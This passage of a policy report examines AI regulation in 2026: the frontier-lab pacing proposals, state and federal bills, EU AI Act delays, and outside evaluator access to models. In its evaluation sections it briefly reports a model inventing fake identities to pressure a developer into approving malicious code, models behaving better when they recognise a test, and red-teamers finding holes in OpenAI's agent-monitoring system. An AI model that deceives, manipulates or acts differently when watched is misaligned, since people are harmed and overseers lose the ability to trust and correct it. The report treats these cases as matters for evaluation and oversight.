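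The two November essays differ on this point. Amodei's plan needs no agreement between companies, because an agency would impose the same limits on all of them. Companies would probably need an exemption if they had to settle the shared limits in Altman and Brockman's essay among themselves. The slowdowns Anthropic and OpenAI have announced so far don't raise the problem if each company decided on its own.

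### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks had earlier warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. Other critics saw an attempt to impress investors. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic sold shares to the public (Stan, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026).

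The power to block training in Amodei's plan could work as a barrier to entry. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, describes it as close to a "license to train". Licensing can shut out new competitors, and Stigler's airline regulator admitted no new major carrier for decades. An agency that learned what safe training looks like from Anthropic and OpenAI might treat their methods as the only acceptable ones. Open-weight developers would be especially vulnerable if the agency decided not to count safeguards that users can remove.

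But a barrier to new competitors is not enough to establish Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Capture also requires an outcome that harms the public, and Congress has not passed the plan. A company looking for protection would also be unlikely to ask for more lawsuits and state laws. Whether the rules would burden small developers depends on where legislators set the thresholds, and states have already shown that they can exempt companies with low revenue. If a new competitor became large enough to train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's, there would be a safety reason to apply the same rules to it.

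Some critics who want regulation distrust the companies' proposals too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no rules are needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the September essay's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks obey their supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, and a voluntary evaluator has no such power. The November plan partly answers this objection by adding an agency that can block models.

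### Separating self-interest from sincerity

One useful test is whether a company supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals. The leaked draft does badly on this test. Its evaluators would cost every company little, so the draft wasn't an obvious way to burden competitors, but its protections against state laws and sudden government orders would most benefit companies at the frontier. Anthropic had recently been the target of such orders. The draft looks more like an attempt to head off stricter rules than an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

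The November plan does better, though not as well as it first appears. Karpf described Anthropic in September as the company winning the AI race, and the leader would be the first to reach any limit on capabilities. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and has to wait 90 days. The rival closes half the gap, but then has to wait 90 days at the same point, which restores the six-month lead. A uniform wait therefore delays the leader and reduces its revenue but leaves it in first place. The leader would lose more if AI had begun to speed up its own development, because its lead would otherwise have kept growing. A rival that published open weights might never satisfy the agency.

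Another test is to compare a company's private requests with its public ones. Anthropic wrote the draft for a few congressional offices and did not expect the public to read it, so it is unusually good evidence of what the company was prepared to accept. The draft was weaker than the proposals in Amodei's September essay. Cimino said the essay's ideas were too new to turn into legislation, which may be true of speed limits, but licensing auditors is not a new idea. Amodei's account of promoting bills stronger than SB 53 in five states counts in the company's favour if the texts of those bills support it.

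Outsiders can also check whether the company already does what it wants the law to require. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but its voluntary 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the measures to be ruinous. The shorter wait doesn't show whether the company is sincere, since a company might choose it for fear of losing ground to rivals that don't wait, or just for publicity.

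Amodei prefers to be judged on a longer record. In a reply to Calvin, included in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed choices that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and the clash with the Pentagon. Calvin had listed nine reasons for doubt, including the leaked bill, the weakening of Anthropic's earlier promise to stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks circumstances forced the company to make several of them.

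Refusing the Pentagon's terms is the hardest item on Amodei's list to explain as profit-seeking, since it brought Anthropic into conflict with a government that could seriously harm it. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle ahead of its own interests, but it is little help in judging whether a particular bill is well designed.

Amodei has said he will personally lobby at the state and federal levels in the coming months. If a bill with licensed evaluators and an agency able to halt training comes close to passing, the amendments Anthropic requests will be better evidence of whether it wants to be bound than its essays are. A company that wants to be bound should oppose changes that weaken the agency, even when those changes would save it money.

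## How AI laws are opposed, weakened, delayed and overridden

Legislators usually write AI bills and companies respond, though Anthropic drafted one itself in 2026. Companies may try to defeat a bill, weaken it, delay its requirements or persuade a higher level of government to override it. They have put much of their case in writing, so outsiders can compare their requests with what legislators did.

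### Opposing a bill: California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

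The main companies objected to different things. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should handle these risks. Wiener replied that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision. He added that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

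Meta was more specific in its June letter, saying the bill would discourage open-weight releases, rely on safety standards that did not yet exist and add to a patchwork of state rules. Google argued that some requirements were not technically feasible. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, complained of "arbitrary and shifting thresholds" that would burden small companies. A state board could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million spending threshold, and few start-ups spend that much on training a model.

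Anthropic asked for changes instead of a veto. In July it urged Wiener to drop a planned new agency and to bar the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. It wanted courts to judge developers after a catastrophe, partly on the quality of their safety plans. Legislators dropped the agency in August and limited early lawsuits to imminent threats to public safety. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported the bill.

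The most serious objection was that the bill would make developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything its millions of users will do with it. Critics compared the bill to holding an engine manufacturer liable for the use of its engine in a getaway car. But the final version required only reasonable care. If criminals had used a model in a cyberattack that did $600 million of damage, the state would have had to show that the developer had been careless and that the model had materially helped them. American courts already apply a similar negligence test to makers of other products.

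The bill also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which addressed part of the objection about open models. The ban on unreasonably risky releases was harder for Meta to accept. A company publishing its weights would have had to assume that somebody would remove the safeguards, and for a sufficiently dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant not publishing at all.

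Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. Read literally, his objections are an argument for a law that covers more models. He said little about liability.

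We can't tell from the companies' letters how much they influenced Newsom. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, as had some academics. In his message, Newsom mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He could have worried about losing that industry even if no company had written to him.

### Weakening a bill: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

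After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. Wiener used the report to develop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks |
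| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how they use evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training; 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

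SB 53 caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to $50 million for a model that used $500 million of computing. But SB 1047 reserved such large penalties for violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary cases. SB 53 is also tougher in some respects, since it requires developers to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

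Legislators left SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and audits out of SB 53. These had been among the most demanding parts of SB 1047, and Newsom's stated reasons for the veto don't explain their removal. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold he had criticised and exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. Those duties still don't depend on whether a model makes important decisions or handles sensitive data.

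California's SB 53 lets a developer do very little, because it lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum quality. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis of federal legislation, describes xAI's framework as a bare-bones document that covers the company's safety practices in cursory and general terms. Under SB 53, California can't require xAI to match the detail of its competitors' frameworks.

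New York's RAISE Act lost many of the same provisions. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a new office that can write further rules.

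The best argument for the New York amendments is that companies can follow one set of requirements more easily than two, but the states could also have achieved this by both adopting New York's stricter version. New York's surviving 72-hour deadline suggests that companies can cope with some differences. Both states require a report within 24 hours when the danger is imminent, and a company that reports every other incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

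### Capture or better drafting?

The two states are typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Company lobbying might explain this, but legislators might also have concluded that developers already had workable practices and that requiring those was safer than inventing new ones.

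The letters meet only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. They show what the companies wanted, and Anthropic's letter shows that a company could get a bill changed, but evidence that the public lost by it is missing. For example, Anthropic's request to limit early lawsuits may have removed a useful safeguard, or it may have prevented officials from suing over harmless mistakes.

A change to a bill is more likely to reflect better drafting if people with no stake in the companies independently recommended it. Newsom's expert group recommended much of what ended up in SB 53. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. The other two had no such well-known tie, and the group also supported third-party evaluation, which did little to favour developers.

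The removal of mandatory audits is therefore the strongest candidate for regulatory capture in SB 53. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, although the expert report had favoured outside evaluation. However, Bullock expects auditors to be lenient with their clients when no agency sets auditing standards, a risk he also saw in Anthropic's draft bill. A legislature that couldn't set up a competent regulator might reasonably decide that such audits weren't worth requiring.

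Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028 and will cover many of the same companies, will provide better evidence. If auditors find serious breaches that the companies' published reports had concealed, California gave up something valuable by dropping audits. Finding little after thorough inspections would strengthen the case for dropping them. Researchers will need to know which records the auditors examined as well as what they concluded, because a clean report after a cursory audit would prove nothing.

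Records of who asked for each amendment would also help. If a company lobbied against the audits in private while publicly welcoming outside scrutiny, that would be good evidence of intent. If the objection came instead from state officials who would have had to receive and check the reports, better drafting would be the more likely explanation.

### Delaying a law: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, were due to begin in August 2026. Duties for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, were due to begin in August 2027.

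The European Commission arranged for independent experts to write a code of practice explaining what the EU AI Act's broad wording required of developers of general-purpose models. Companies, academics and campaigners commented on it. The code was due by May 2, 2025, but it appeared on July 10, about three weeks before the developers' duties began.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the act. Google signed but warned that the act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

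The code is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties. If the code went beyond the act, refusing to sign was a legitimate way to resist an informal extension of the law. But a regulator will find it harder to check a company that uses its own method than one that follows the same steps as its competitors.

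Industry had more success in delaying the rules for high-risk uses. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend parts of its AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesperson said there would be "no pause", but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package to simplify digital rules.

In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. They also agreed to delay duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The agreement did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

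The companies' best argument was that the technical standards, which fill in the details of the act's general requirements, were late. A company that had to comply before the standards existed could spend heavily on tests and then have to repeat them. This would be hardest for small companies, which can't easily afford lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept.

But the delay also means that someone whom faulty software rejects for a job in early 2027 will lack protections that would have applied under the original timetable. Companies also help write the standards, so if missing standards justify postponing the law, a company that wants more time has a reason to let the committee's work drag on. The Commission's first proposal would have made this problem worse, because the duties would have started only when the standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not ready by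 then. Fixed dates remove that incentive, unless companies expect another postponement.

The delay is hard to attribute to the frontier developers alone. Manufacturers and airlines requested it along with AI companies, and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, also called for a pause. The rules aimed directly at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began on time. Researchers could investigate whether industry deliberately delayed the standards by checking the committee's records for who missed deadlines, who reopened settled questions and whom they worked for.

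### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also include a clause that bars states from regulating a subject, even where a company could obey both federal and state rules. The wording of that clause determines how much state law it overrides.

A federal law can set a floor, which requires certain safeguards but lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents states from going further. A ceiling spares companies from following different state rules, but if the federal rule turns out to be too weak, only Congress can strengthen it.

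Preemption can also override state laws that legislators did not have in mind. Bullock gives the example of a California law that banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating only sales, but the Supreme Court ruled against the state because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses' operations. A court could treat AI laws similarly. If a state required chatbot companies to protect children, and they could comply only by changing how they trained their models, a federal ban on state regulation of training might override the state's law.

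### From the moratorium to the first federal draft

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. According to Bullock, the bill would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. Senators tried to save the provision by linking it to federal money for broadband. State officials of both parties and child-safety groups still opposed it, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

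The companies were divided. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI rules, but Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. A court would have to rule that the law violated the Constitution or an existing federal law, or Congress would have to pass a new law overriding it.

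The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois requirements into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". The plan would also have strengthened the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

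Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Great American AI Act, in the same week. It resembled OpenAI's proposal, but that doesn't show they copied it. The two legislators had been negotiating for months, and both proposals drew on the state laws. Bullock notes that some of the draft's transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word.

The draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said this would cover the three frontier safety laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Her office described the safety laws as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

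Bullock thought the clause reached much further. He argued that it would almost certainly have cancelled parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have cancelled state laws on chatbots and children. He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. The ban would have applied in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expected the dangers to become clearer and states to become more willing to act.

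Brad Carson, who also helps run the election group Public First, made the same complaint to Roll Call, saying the draft would turn the "current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft gave up child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

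The draft did offer something on frontier safety. It would have let a federal agency license auditors and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which could have stopped a developer from publishing a few vague pages. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that the preemption clause made the draft as a whole worse than nothing. He said he would welcome "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress cancels state rules only on the subjects its own rules cover.

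### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The sponsors came much closer to that on July 23. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office announced a separate bill that dealt only with the most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's three groups of developers.

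| Group | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government |
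| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test changes who has to comply. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that has spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI would escape most of California's duties because its revenue is below $500 million, but the federal bill would require it to publish a framework and undergo audits. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would have to meet California's duties but not the federal ones.

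The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is harder than the work of auditors in Illinois, who will check only compliance. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, would require them to report at least every six months, with each report going to the government and the developer at the same time. The bill would also give them almost complete immunity from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Because fear of lawsuits is one of the few things that might deter careless auditing, the public would then depend heavily on the government's willingness to take licences away.

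In some ways the bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident and would have to send the government unredacted copies of the reports it publishes. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead have made the government persuade a judge first.

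An order would have limited effect on open-weight models. It would cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded the weights.

### What it would cancel in state law

The July bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside these three areas.

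This satisfied some critics, including the consumer group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill, according to a press release from Trahan's office. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also leads, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal rules.

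*Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, points out that nothing in it makes the ban on state rules depend on the federal rules surviving. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has often challenged internet laws as violations of free speech, and it or someone else could bring a similar case against the duty to publish safety reports. If a court struck down that duty but left the ban in place, neither the states nor the federal government would require the reports. The post says one added sentence could prevent this.

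Companies have a reasonable case for a single national law. Three similar state laws are manageable, but fifty legislatures could require fifty different audits or give conflicting instructions about the same model. Federal agencies also have more technical staff and more experience writing complicated rules. Without a national law, a company may face improvised federal action. In June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

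The case for broad preemption is weaker. A company that only wants to avoid conflicting rules should be content if Congress cancels state laws on subjects that federal law already covers. A company that pushes to cancel state laws on other subjects, or before any federal rules exist, is asking for less regulation. The ten-year moratorium fits this second description. Comparing the amendments companies requested in June and July would show which kind of preemption each wanted.

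### Where the bill stands

Congress moved slowly on AI bills. After the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee session in September to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan still listed the bill that month as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 other AI measures or packages over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

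On November 19, Trahan released a revised version that would set a federal floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. Companies would therefore lose much of the uniformity they had hoped for. The revised version also added AI that improves itself as a new category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The day before, a report that Newsom had commissioned called for giving California the power to limit self-improving AI and shut models down in an emergency, and for placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The July bill would probably have blocked the monitors as a form of outside verification, although its effect on the shutdown power is less clear. If federal law set only a minimum standard, California could pursue both. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with legislators on the proposals starting in January.

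The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress that Democrats control.

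## What AI companies let outsiders see, test and say

The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Otherwise, outsiders generally need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or internal records. The company decides what evaluators may see and often what they may publish.

### Levels of access

An evaluator who has only the public product has what researchers call black-box access. They can ask the product for help with a weapon, for example, and see how it responds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, describes two deeper levels: grey-box access to some of a model's internal workings, and white-box access to its weights, architecture and all its internal activity. Training data, source code, logs and company documents belong to a separate category, "outside-the-box"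 access, because an evaluator could have these without the weights.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same service as any customer | Whether users can get dangerous help despite the safeguards | What unreleased models can do |
| Black-box, before release | Answers from an unreleased model, sometimes with its written reasoning | Dangerous abilities, while the company can still delay the release | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts and tools fail to bring out |
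| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Causes that lie in the parts the evaluator can't see |
| White-box | The weights and all internal activity | Signs of knowledge that the model's answers don't show | How the company trained the model and how its staff use it |
| Outside-the-box | Training records, logs, documents, staff, versions of the model without safeguards | Internal use, security and the pace of progress | Whatever the records and staff leave out |

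Black-box tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, since one correct answer is enough, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. A model may be able to explain how to grow a virus but refuse until someone finds the right prompt. Evaluators can check for this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Its written reasoning sometimes shows this, so evaluators ask to read it unedited.

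Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that better software around a weaker model could let it outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests only the model can therefore underestimate what it does in practice.

Even a model's full weights wouldn't show whether a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. To check this at OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system. METR reported that the two found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

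Outside evaluators have only recently gained deep access to AI models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes them as often limited to black-box tests, and proposes three standard levels that each pair access to the model with information about it. Europe's code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but a company and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is appropriate.

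### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR looked much further inside a developer between August and October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. Nobody can learn this by testing a released product. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

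The data included measurements from training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

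METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind this estimate. An index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

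METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and said the details were commercially sensitive.

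The company's reason is serious. A description of which methods work best, and what still limits them, would help any competitor. If AI is already advancing faster than safety research, helping more companies to speed up would also make the public less safe. However, the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so a company worried only about its rivals would likely make them too. Letting a government agency read the full report in confidence would help to distinguish the two motives, since it would reveal nothing to competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

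METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader version of this point in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that researchers don't yet have settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that until they do, outsiders need to see the evidence, because safety standards can't be built on judgements that nobody can inspect.

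The access was still useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The vaguer public wording does not seem to have protected any trade secret.

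The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have hastened the announcement.

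Anthropic also kept some control over which questions METR examined. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Who may edit the result

OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication in 2025. Sato, a METR researcher, said the redactions were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of them affected METR's conclusions, and thought such a review was reasonable for work that was never meant as formal oversight.

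In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. None of the four could veto METR's industry-wide report, but until a company approved the release of its information, it could have left the project without the public knowing. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it designed the project partly to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

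Anthropic changed its terms for outside review during the year. It could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it blocked nothing and made no redactions. Under terms announced that month, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, though it decides what falls into them. For the acceleration study, METR says Anthropic has a wider right to redact any non-public information. METR is still allowed to tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it.

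An evaluator who sees the whole document can also judge whether the redactions are fair. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied four criteria to a later set. This gives the public some protection without exposing any secrets, but only if the evaluator is willing to object. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It has still criticised Anthropic, writing in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions (METR, 2026).

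### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not specify who would decide what to tell the public.

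Neither institute can stop a release, and the British one has said from the start that it does not certify any system as safe. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to give the British institute access before release, months after a summit hosted by the prime minister where they had agreed to government testing.

Governments have an advantage over nonprofits such as METR in some areas, because their staff can hold security clearances and already know a lot about biological and nuclear weapons. A company can show government staff a dangerous result that it could not safely show METR. But the tests also carry risks. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of a test by the British institute in which Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of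 real-world harm.

### How companies have kept their promises

Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on these commitments. The same year, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* are updated regularly and cover a wider range of topics. Their latest scores used here are from December 2025.

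| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Graded 16 companies' public conduct against their eight White House commitments | Average 53%; best, OpenAI, 83%; average on weight security 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Stelling and colleagues | Graded 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries | Scores from 8% to 35% |
| Stanford index | Scored 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each developer discloses | Average 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024; range 14 to 95 |
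| Future of Life Institute index | Outside experts graded eight companies, using 35 indicators | Best grade C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI |

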